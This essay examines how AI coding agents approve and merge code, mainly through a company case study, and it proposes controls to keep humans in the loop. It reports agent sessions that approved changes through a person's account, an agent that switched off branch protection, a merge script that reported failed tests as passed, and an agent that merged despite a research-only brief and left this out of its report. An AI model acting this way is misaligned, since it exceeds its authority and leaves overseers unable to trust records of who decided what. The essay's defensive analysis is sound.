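Chung and Hassan (2026), in *Collaborator or Assistant?*, looked for merges that agents authorised. They reconstructed the history of 29,585 agent pull requests in public repositories, mostly from spring and summer 2025, and identified which account made the first commit and which performed the merge. For Cursor, Devin and Copilot, agents started at least 96% of the pull requests. But across all five tools in the study, automated accounts performed only 54 merges (0.24% of all merges).

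Even in those 54 merges, a person may have made the decision. In 33 of them, a person had reviewed the change before the automated account merged it. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person might have turned on automatic merging or waived a rule for that change. Chung and Hassan conclude that the logs show who executed a merge but not who decided to make it.

The study treats the 21 merges, 0.07% of the sample, as an upper limit on how often agents made the final decision. That limit holds only for agents with identifiable accounts. The study classified an account as an agent if GitHub marked it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "claude", so an agent that merged through a developer's ordinary account would have counted as a human. Measuring how often that happens requires the agents' session records, which public repositories don't normally contain.

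### Twelve weeks at Bashi AI

Manji had such records for *Who Approved This?* (2026) because he was studying his own company, Bashi AI, a London startup that builds credit-analysis software. He is its technical lead and works with two other engineers. The company was preparing for SOC 2, an audit of how a service company controls its systems and protects customer data, so it had to explain how every change reached the product.

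Manji ran many Claude Code sessions in parallel, and they mostly used his own GitHub account. One session coordinated the work and ran the merges. Another reviewed his colleagues' pull requests and submitted approvals. His account could change branch protection, and no agent had its own GitHub identity.

The repository had 786 merged pull requests between 21 July and 16 October 2026. Manji associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 carried an explicit marker, and he infers that agents were involved in the other 428 because they came from his account. Saved transcripts support the inference, showing that a session had opened 330 of the 342 such pull requests he could check. He also matched approvals and merges to commands that agents had issued shortly before them, and 29 of the 30 matches he checked by hand were right.

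From 3 October, branch protection on main required a passing check and an approval from an account other than the author's, and nobody suspended either condition. Manji recomputed both for each merge from GitHub's records rather than trust GitHub's enforcement. Excluding automated dependency updates, all 263 merges into main in this period met both conditions.

| Account that gave the only valid approval | Merges | What is known about the decision |
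|---|---|---|
| An engineer's | 192 | One of the two engineers reports that agents draft the reviews and that the engineer checks their findings and decides |
| The technical lead's | 71 | An agent submitted every approval, and nobody recorded who decided |

The 71 merges are 27% of the total. In 57 of them, the change itself carried agent markers, so agents worked on both the code and the approval, even though GitHub showed one person making the change and another approving it.

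Manji had made some of the decisions on those 71 changes himself and let a session pass them on, and had left others to sessions he had told to look for faults. He kept no record of which were which. These 71 approvals can't serve as evidence of a person's decision, and the number of changes that no person looked at could be anywhere from zero to 71. The other 192 aren't proven human decisions either, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines.

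### Merges that went around the rule

In the first ten weeks, when administrators could merge without approval, only 103 of 391 merges had both a valid approval and a passing check. Later merges that lacked one or both are more instructive because the team was by then trying to follow the rule.

Between 28 September and 2 October, 17 changes entered protected branches while enforcement was suspended. Nearly all of them went in under a recorded emergency procedure for a security repair. Thirteen received an approval afterwards and four never did. Agent sessions made every change to the protection settings that Manji found in the transcripts. They could do so because the account they used to approve and merge also had permission to switch off the rule they were working under.

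During the same emergency, a merge script recorded four merges as having passed their tests. Three had failed, and no test run had started for the fourth when it was merged. The script had read a summary of the results instead of the required check, and because enforcement was off, nothing else blocked the merges.

On 14 October, an agent merged seven pull requests into unprotected working branches in 58 seconds. For six of them, the approval was for an earlier revision and the tests hadn't started. This broke no rule, because the policy covered only main and production. The tests later passed, and the combined change of 1,325 lines needed a new approval and a passing check before it could enter main. But GitHub's history attributes all seven merges to the technical lead. Whoever approved the combined change may also have read each part less closely than they would have in a separate pull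 request.

Manji had given his agents 45 standing written corrections for later sessions. Three were backed by a technical mechanism, seven were partly backed by one, and 35 were only instructions. He sorted them with a model's help, and no second person checked the result. The agent that merged two pull requests despite a research-only brief was also his. Its report didn't mention the merges, so he learned of them only from a routine query.

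The study covers one company, one repository, three engineers and two weeks of full enforcement. Manji directed the agents, chose which incidents to record, manages the two engineers he surveyed, and wrote the paper with AI assistance. No auditor has assessed his evidence, so the 27% can't serve as an estimate for other companies. But one well-documented case is enough to show that a repository can meet a two-person rule on every merge while an agent fills one of the two roles.

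### Repairs, and which of them the company tried

Manji proposes several changes, most of which Bashi AI had not tested when he wrote.

| Repair | Problem it addresses | Used at Bashi AI during the study |
|---|---|---|
| Give each agent role its own identity | An agent's approval looks like a person's | No |
| Count approvals only from listed people | An agent with its own identity can still approve | No |
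| Let only people change protection settings | An agent can suspend the rule it works under | No |
| Cancel approvals when the head revision changes | The approval may cover older code | Yes, on main and production only |
| Make merge scripts read the required check on the head revision | A script can mistake a failed test for a passed one | Yes, after the misread results |

An agent with a separate identity can still approve pull requests, because the GitHub permission that lets an account open them also lets it submit reviews. Manji suggests a code-owners file that lists only people and a rule that requires an owner's approval. An agent could then still comment and approve, but its approval wouldn't satisfy the rule. Charlie Labs recommends a similar set-up with a pattern that covers every file. Because a later matching line overrides the general one, every line in the code-owners file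 has to name only people.

Giving agents separate identities could also let people approve their own agents' work. The account of Manji, the technical lead, had opened the pull requests behind 185 of the 263 merges, so an engineer had to approve them. If agents had opened them under their own names, Manji would no longer have been the recorded author and could have approved them alone. GitHub prevents this for its Copilot cloud agent by not counting the approval of whoever assigned the work. A team that creates its own agent accounts needs an equivalent rule, and has to record who started each session to enforce it.

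None of this helps if an agent can still use a person's login. An agent running on a developer's laptop with a logged-in GitHub tool can in effect use the developer's account. Manji argues that a record of a decision counts as independent evidence only if it arrives through a channel the agent cannot use. The shop could have its payments team approve changes in a browser and keep any credential that can submit an approval off the machines where agents run.

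At Bashi AI, Manji would have needed only about 12 hours over two weeks to review the 71 changes himself, at ten minutes each. A team with ten times as many changes would need a different approach, such as openly moving some of them to level 4.

Cancelling old approvals is the fix with the most evidence. In the last three weeks of the study, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals on 84 pull requests because the head revision had changed, and 83 of the 84 received a new approval before merging. This creates some pointless work. In 29 cases the new commit only brought the branch up to date with main, and one engineer described approving the same change again as "close to zero effort".

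### AI approvals under their own name

An agent can also approve openly. Since September 2026, an approval from GitHub's Copilot reviewer can count towards a repository's required number of approvals. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* describes a public preview that is off by default. An enterprise can keep it off everywhere, and repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve. A new commit cancels Copilot's approval, as it does a person's. Copilot also adds a readiness assessment to every review, but the assessment alone doesn't count towards the required approvals.

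Suppose the shop's main branch requires one approval. If an administrator turns on Copilot's approvals without a path limit, Copilot can supply that approval for any change not subject to another rule. If the limit is `docs/`, documentation changes move to level 4 and all others stay at level 3. GitHub's notice doesn't specify whether all changed files must be within the limit or only some, or whether Copilot can satisfy a code-owner rule, so the shop should test both in a disposable repository first.

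*GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests* (Smith, 2026) reports that in late August GitHub extended Copilot's reviews to pull requests that bots and Copilot's own cloud agent open. If Copilot can also approve those pull requests, one vendor's agents could both write and approve a change, and related models may overlook the same fault.

Anthropic introduced Claude Ship, which has three parts, on 23 November 2026. Code Review comments on pull requests, and PR Steward repairs failed tests and merge conflicts but does not merge pull requests. Only Claude Approvals approves them, by applying a policy that the team writes in ordinary language and stores in the repository. As recently as March, Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* described approval as "still a human call".

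| | Copilot approvals | Claude Approvals |
|---|---|---|
| What it may approve | Pull requests in repositories where administrators allow it, within any chosen file paths | Whatever the team's written policy allows |
| What turns it on | An administrator's setting | A policy file on the default branch, unless an administrator disables the feature |
| How a person stays involved | Path limits and the repository's other merge rules | The policy can require human approval for chosen kinds of change |

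The Tech Portal's *Anthropic launches Claude Ship, an AI agent that can approve code changes* (2026) reports from the product's documentation that a change can go from pull request to merged code without a person if GitHub's automatic merging is on and a policy permits it. A policy written in prose can draw distinctions that file paths can't. For example, the shop could allow new wording for payment errors but not new amounts, even within one file. But a model has to interpret the prose, and ITPro's *Anthropic's new Claude Ship service hands the reins to agents* quotes the company's warning that the product "may miss bugs, security vulnerabilities, or other issues."

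The policy file needs a human owner, like any other rule file that an agent could edit. According to *Anthropic launches Claude Ship to let AI agents approve code* (Spargo, 2026), a team can choose whether a change's author counts towards the human approvals its policy requires. The shop should not count the author. If a developer's agent opens pull requests through the developer's account, counting the author would let an account that the agent controls meet the requirement for human approval.

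When an AI approves a merge under its own identity, the record at least shows who approved it. If Bashi AI's sessions had done this, GitHub would have shown the 71 merges as approved by software, and a customer or auditor could have judged them accordingly. The risk is that someone can change what "one approval required" means by turning on AI approvals in a separate setting. A team that turns them on should therefore restate the rule as one approval from a person, or one from a person or a named program.

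### The dispute over mandatory human review

If software can approve changes openly, a company has to decide whether to keep requiring a person. The case against the requirement has four premises:

1. Reviewers often approve changes without examining them properly.
2. Such approvals prevent few faults.
3. Software can check the changes at least as well.
4. A company can remain accountable for a change that no person has approved.

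The main evidence for the claim that reviewers don't look properly is Vercel's finding that people approved over half of its pull requests without a comment. But Chung and Hassan point out that a 30-second approval and a thorough review look the same in the logs. Manji instead asked his engineers to rate, on a five-point scale, whether they read and understood every changed line. One answered 3 and the other 4. The sample is only two people answering their manager, but their answers fit the weaker claim that an approval doesn't guarantee somebody read the whole change.

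It is harder to tell whether partial reading prevents faults. Vercel's reviewers requested changes on 0.9% of low-risk pull requests. At that rate, they would send back about two of the roughly 230 that now merge each week without a reviewer. Some of those requests may have concerned style, and none of Vercel's unreviewed changes were reverted, which suggests that few requests concerned serious faults.

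Engineers at Bashi AI gave examples of reviews that mattered. One engineer ran a new test five times and saw it fail three times, although the automated run had passed, and the agent's change was fixed before it merged. The same engineer approved two other changes on the condition that someone first corrected a figure that would otherwise have passed as valid. GitHub has no conditional approvals, so it counted both as full approvals, and the changes merged without the correction. Requesting changes instead would have blocked the merge.

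Both engineers told Manji that review helped when they tested a change against something outside it, such as real data or boundary values. It added little when they only read the code or confirmed what the automated tests had shown. The two sides disagree less than they seem to, since many of Vercel's silent approvals may be the kind these engineers also consider nearly worthless. A merge rule can require an approval but can't make the reviewer test anything. The shop could ask whoever approves a payment change to write down what they compared it with. A reviewer who had checked the 10-second limit against the banks' actual response times would have found the fault that the test suite missed.

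Manji cites Monperrus, who argues in *The End of Code Review* (2026) that inspection by agents will supersede human review. Anthropic's figures give this some support. The company reports that the share of its pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its reviewing agents. But more comments don't necessarily mean fewer faults, and an agent can't apply knowledge that the payments team hasn't written down. Having a person check the agent's findings doesn't fully solve this, because that person may never look at what the agent missed.

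The examples from Bashi AI show that a useful review tests the change against real data, but an agent with access to the same data might run the same tests, so the examples don't refute Monperrus either. Nobody in this dispute has published a comparison of people and agents reviewing the same changes with the same access.

Critics of automated approval argue mainly from accountability. Smith observes that a tool doesn't get fired or answer for a failure as a reviewer does. Many open-source projects take a similar view. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, classified 281 policies on AI contributions, mostly from popular projects. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI-written code and 14.9% forbid it. But 67.3% require a high level of human involvement, such as understanding and testing the change, and 43.4% hold the human contributor responsible.

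Some projects bar autonomous agents altogether. Hora and colleagues counted 188 measures against low-quality AI contributions across 281 policies, and 26 of the measures (13.8%) were such bans. If no policy contributed more than one ban, about 9% of the policies contain one.

These policies are evidence that a person should understand a change before submitting it. They are weaker evidence that a second person must approve it, because they mainly govern outsiders whose work the maintainers can still refuse, and volunteers have little time to read poor submissions. Making a person responsible can also make agents harder to trace. The Python project Requests tells contributors to remove AI co-author tags and take ownership of every line. This makes clear who is answerable, but it removes the kind of marker that Manji used to identify agents' work.

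A company can therefore stay accountable without an approval on each change, as long as a named person has accepted the risk for that class of changes. A stronger reason to require review is that someone can name a test that a reviewer would run and the automated checks would not, as with payments at the shop. If nobody can name one, a required approval mostly adds delay and a record that overstates how closely the change was reviewed.

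### What SOC 2 requires of an approval

SOC 2 criterion CC8.1 calls for organisations to authorise, test, approve and implement changes in a controlled way. Manji reads it as not requiring review by two people, though companies sometimes defend mandatory review by saying that auditors insist on it. Bashi AI chose to offer a second account's approval as its evidence of meeting the criterion.

Vercel likewise reads its obligations as requiring a consistent and auditable process for changes, but not necessarily manual peer review. It involved its head of governance, risk and compliance in the design and says it stayed compliant throughout. It also argues that its records improved, because 52% of approvals under mandatory review came with no documentation, while the classifier now writes a reason for every pull request. A written reason helps an investigator, but it records only what the model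 produced, which may be wrong. Both readings come from companies with an interest in the answer, so a team should ask its own auditor before relying on them.

The table lists questions an auditor might ask and what GitHub's records can contribute.

| Question | What GitHub records | What the team must record itself |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved the change? | The account, the time and the revision | Whether a person or an agent decided, and which session submitted the approval |
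| Did the tests pass first? | The result and time of each run | What the required check contained on that date |
| Did anything bypass the process? | The current protection settings | Every earlier change to the settings, who made it and why |
| Who merged it? | The account and the time | The session or script that merged it, and on whose instruction |

Bashi AI's GitHub plan did not include API access to the organisation's audit log, so Manji had to reconstruct past settings from the company's change log and the transcripts. Agents had helped write that change log, which also contained the four misreported test results.

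Manji expects an auditor to examine changes that reached production. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 changes with agent-submitted approvals had done so, and he thinks an auditor would take those approvals for decisions by the technical lead. He plans to disclose the practice in the system description the company gives its auditor. He also expects an auditor to distinguish the 13 emergency merges that someone approved afterwards from the four that nobody approved, since the criterion allows for emergency changes.

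Whether a change complies depends on both the shop's process and how the shop describes that process to the auditor. A harmless documentation edit that merges at level 4 violates the shop's control if the shop has said that a second person approves every change, but it complies if the shop has said that software approves documentation edits under a written rule with a named owner.
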